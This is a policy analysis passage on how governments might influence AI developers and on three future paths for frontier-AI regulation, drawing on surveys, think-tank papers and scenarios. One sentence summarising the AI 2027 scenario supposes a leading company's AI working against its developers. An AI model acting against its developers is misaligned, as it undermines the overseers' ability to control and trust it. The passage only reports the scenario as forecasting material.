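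Governments have several ways to influence developers that never joined a scheme.

| Lever | Whom it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Companies that offer models to local customers | Weights that people download from abroad |
| Cloud providers | Users who rent computers to run large models | Private servers, foreign clouds and small models |
| Government purchasing | Suppliers that want public contracts | Developers and users with no interest in them |

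Under the AI Act, the EU already uses market access to enforce its rules. A bank in Frankfurt would hesitate to build on a model that the AI Office had ordered off the market, but a criminal would not.

Cloud providers could refuse to host a model that had failed a recognised test, and a few companies supply much of the Western market. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so an agreement between them to refuse to host a competitor's model would invite an antitrust case unless a law required it.

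Purchasing rules work best when they cover the whole supply chain. The US government is unlikely to buy directly from DeepSeek, but it might buy software from an American start-up that uses DeepSeek's model. If agencies accepted only products built on tested models, the start-up would have to choose another model or get that one tested. All three levers work better on legitimate businesses than on attackers, so they can limit how widely a dangerous model spreads but cannot keep it from the people most likely to misuse it.

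### Forecasts, surveys and scenarios

The published forecasts are more useful for seeing what could happen than for judging how likely it is. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House research paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (March 2026), examines how crises lead to international action. It concludes that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only after a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, and it recommends preparing for one. The Paris Declaration suggests that smaller steps are possible without a catastrophe, although the summer's hacking incidents helped to prompt it.

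*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, draws on extrapolated trends, war games and expert feedback. In it, a leak reveals that a leading company's AI may be working against its developers. In response, the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the company, without waiting for Congress to pass a licensing law. The scenario follows one path in detail and does not estimate the odds of the alternatives.

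Surveys have asked experts what AI developers should do, which is a poor guide to what governments will require. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts a list of 50 practices that developers might adopt, and 51 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports that 98 per cent agreed that developers should let third parties audit their models. Neither this survey nor the work discussed above estimates the chance that any particular rule will be binding in 2036.

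### A private body gains legal backing

In the first of three plausible paths, Congress or a federal agency gives private rules legal force. This would likely follow a deal in which developers accept a compulsory national scheme to escape a growing number of state laws. A change of president in 2029 would make such a deal easier. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could then become something like FINRA, with a public supervisor and penalties, or a law could require developers to pass the Authority's tests.

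Early signs would include a charter that gives independent members a majority, a federal agency that buys only from developers the Authority has approved, and a state attorney general who cites its standards in a lawsuit. A bill that named the Authority or set conditions for recognising such a body would be clearer evidence.

But Trump likes self-policing and opposes binding rules, while Democrats want binding rules and have little reason to let the developers' own body write them. Trahan's bill relies on private verifiers but requires them to be independent of the developers. Turning a private standard into law can also be very slow. The American toy industry's safety standard took 36 years.

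### Regions go their own way

The second path needs no new agreement and has already begun. The EU has a binding law with a code of practice, Chinese regulators rely on standards from a state-led committee, and American states are writing their own rules. Clingendael (2026), a Dutch think tank, contrasts America's market-driven approach with China's state-directed one and says both countries seek influence through technology and standards. The two countries' rules also serve different purposes. Chinese rules require generated content to reflect "socialist core values", which no Western test would measure.

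A dispute over access could drive the regions further apart. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, as the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament. Four days after the shutdown, the Dutch MPs Klos and Dassen (2026) argued in a proposed motion that access to AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions, and asked the government to work with European partners on computing power, research and talent for frontier models. A first large EU fine on an American developer, followed by American tariffs, could also drive the regions apart.

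If this path continues, regulators will reject one another's test results, developers will release different versions of a model in different regions, and the Commission will request harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Private rules would then become binding in some places and stay voluntary in others.

Training and testing separate models for each market is expensive, so a company may prefer to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. OpenAI has partly done this by writing one compliance document for California and Europe. The Paris signatories also want their test results to be comparable. The leading Western developers could therefore run much the same tests even if the laws differ. China would be the most likely exception.

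### An accident, then licences

On the third path, a model plays a clear part in a disaster, such as a cyberattack that cuts off power to millions of people or an epidemic that kills thousands. Governments stop relying on private bodies and require a licence before anyone trains or releases a frontier model. Congress could build on the MONITOR Act, which already contains a licensing system. Most American voters already want the government to write new AI regulations, according to an October poll by Reuters.

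Warning signs would include more frequent or more damaging incidents, insurers excluding AI from more policies, and Republicans sponsoring bills that let the government block a model. An international version might begin with the institution the 21 countries proposed, which would convene states when a model crossed a threshold, possibly before any disaster.

Accidents can strengthen self-regulation instead of replacing it, as INPO and Responsible Care, both created after disasters, show. The hacking incidents of 2026 led to a voluntary accord within months but no federal law. A much worse accident would bring much more pressure for one, but investigators would first have to show that the accident would not have happened without a model, which may be difficult with a biological attack. If the model was an open-weight one from abroad, a licensing requirement could stop American companies from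 releasing similar models, but it could not recall the copies already in use.
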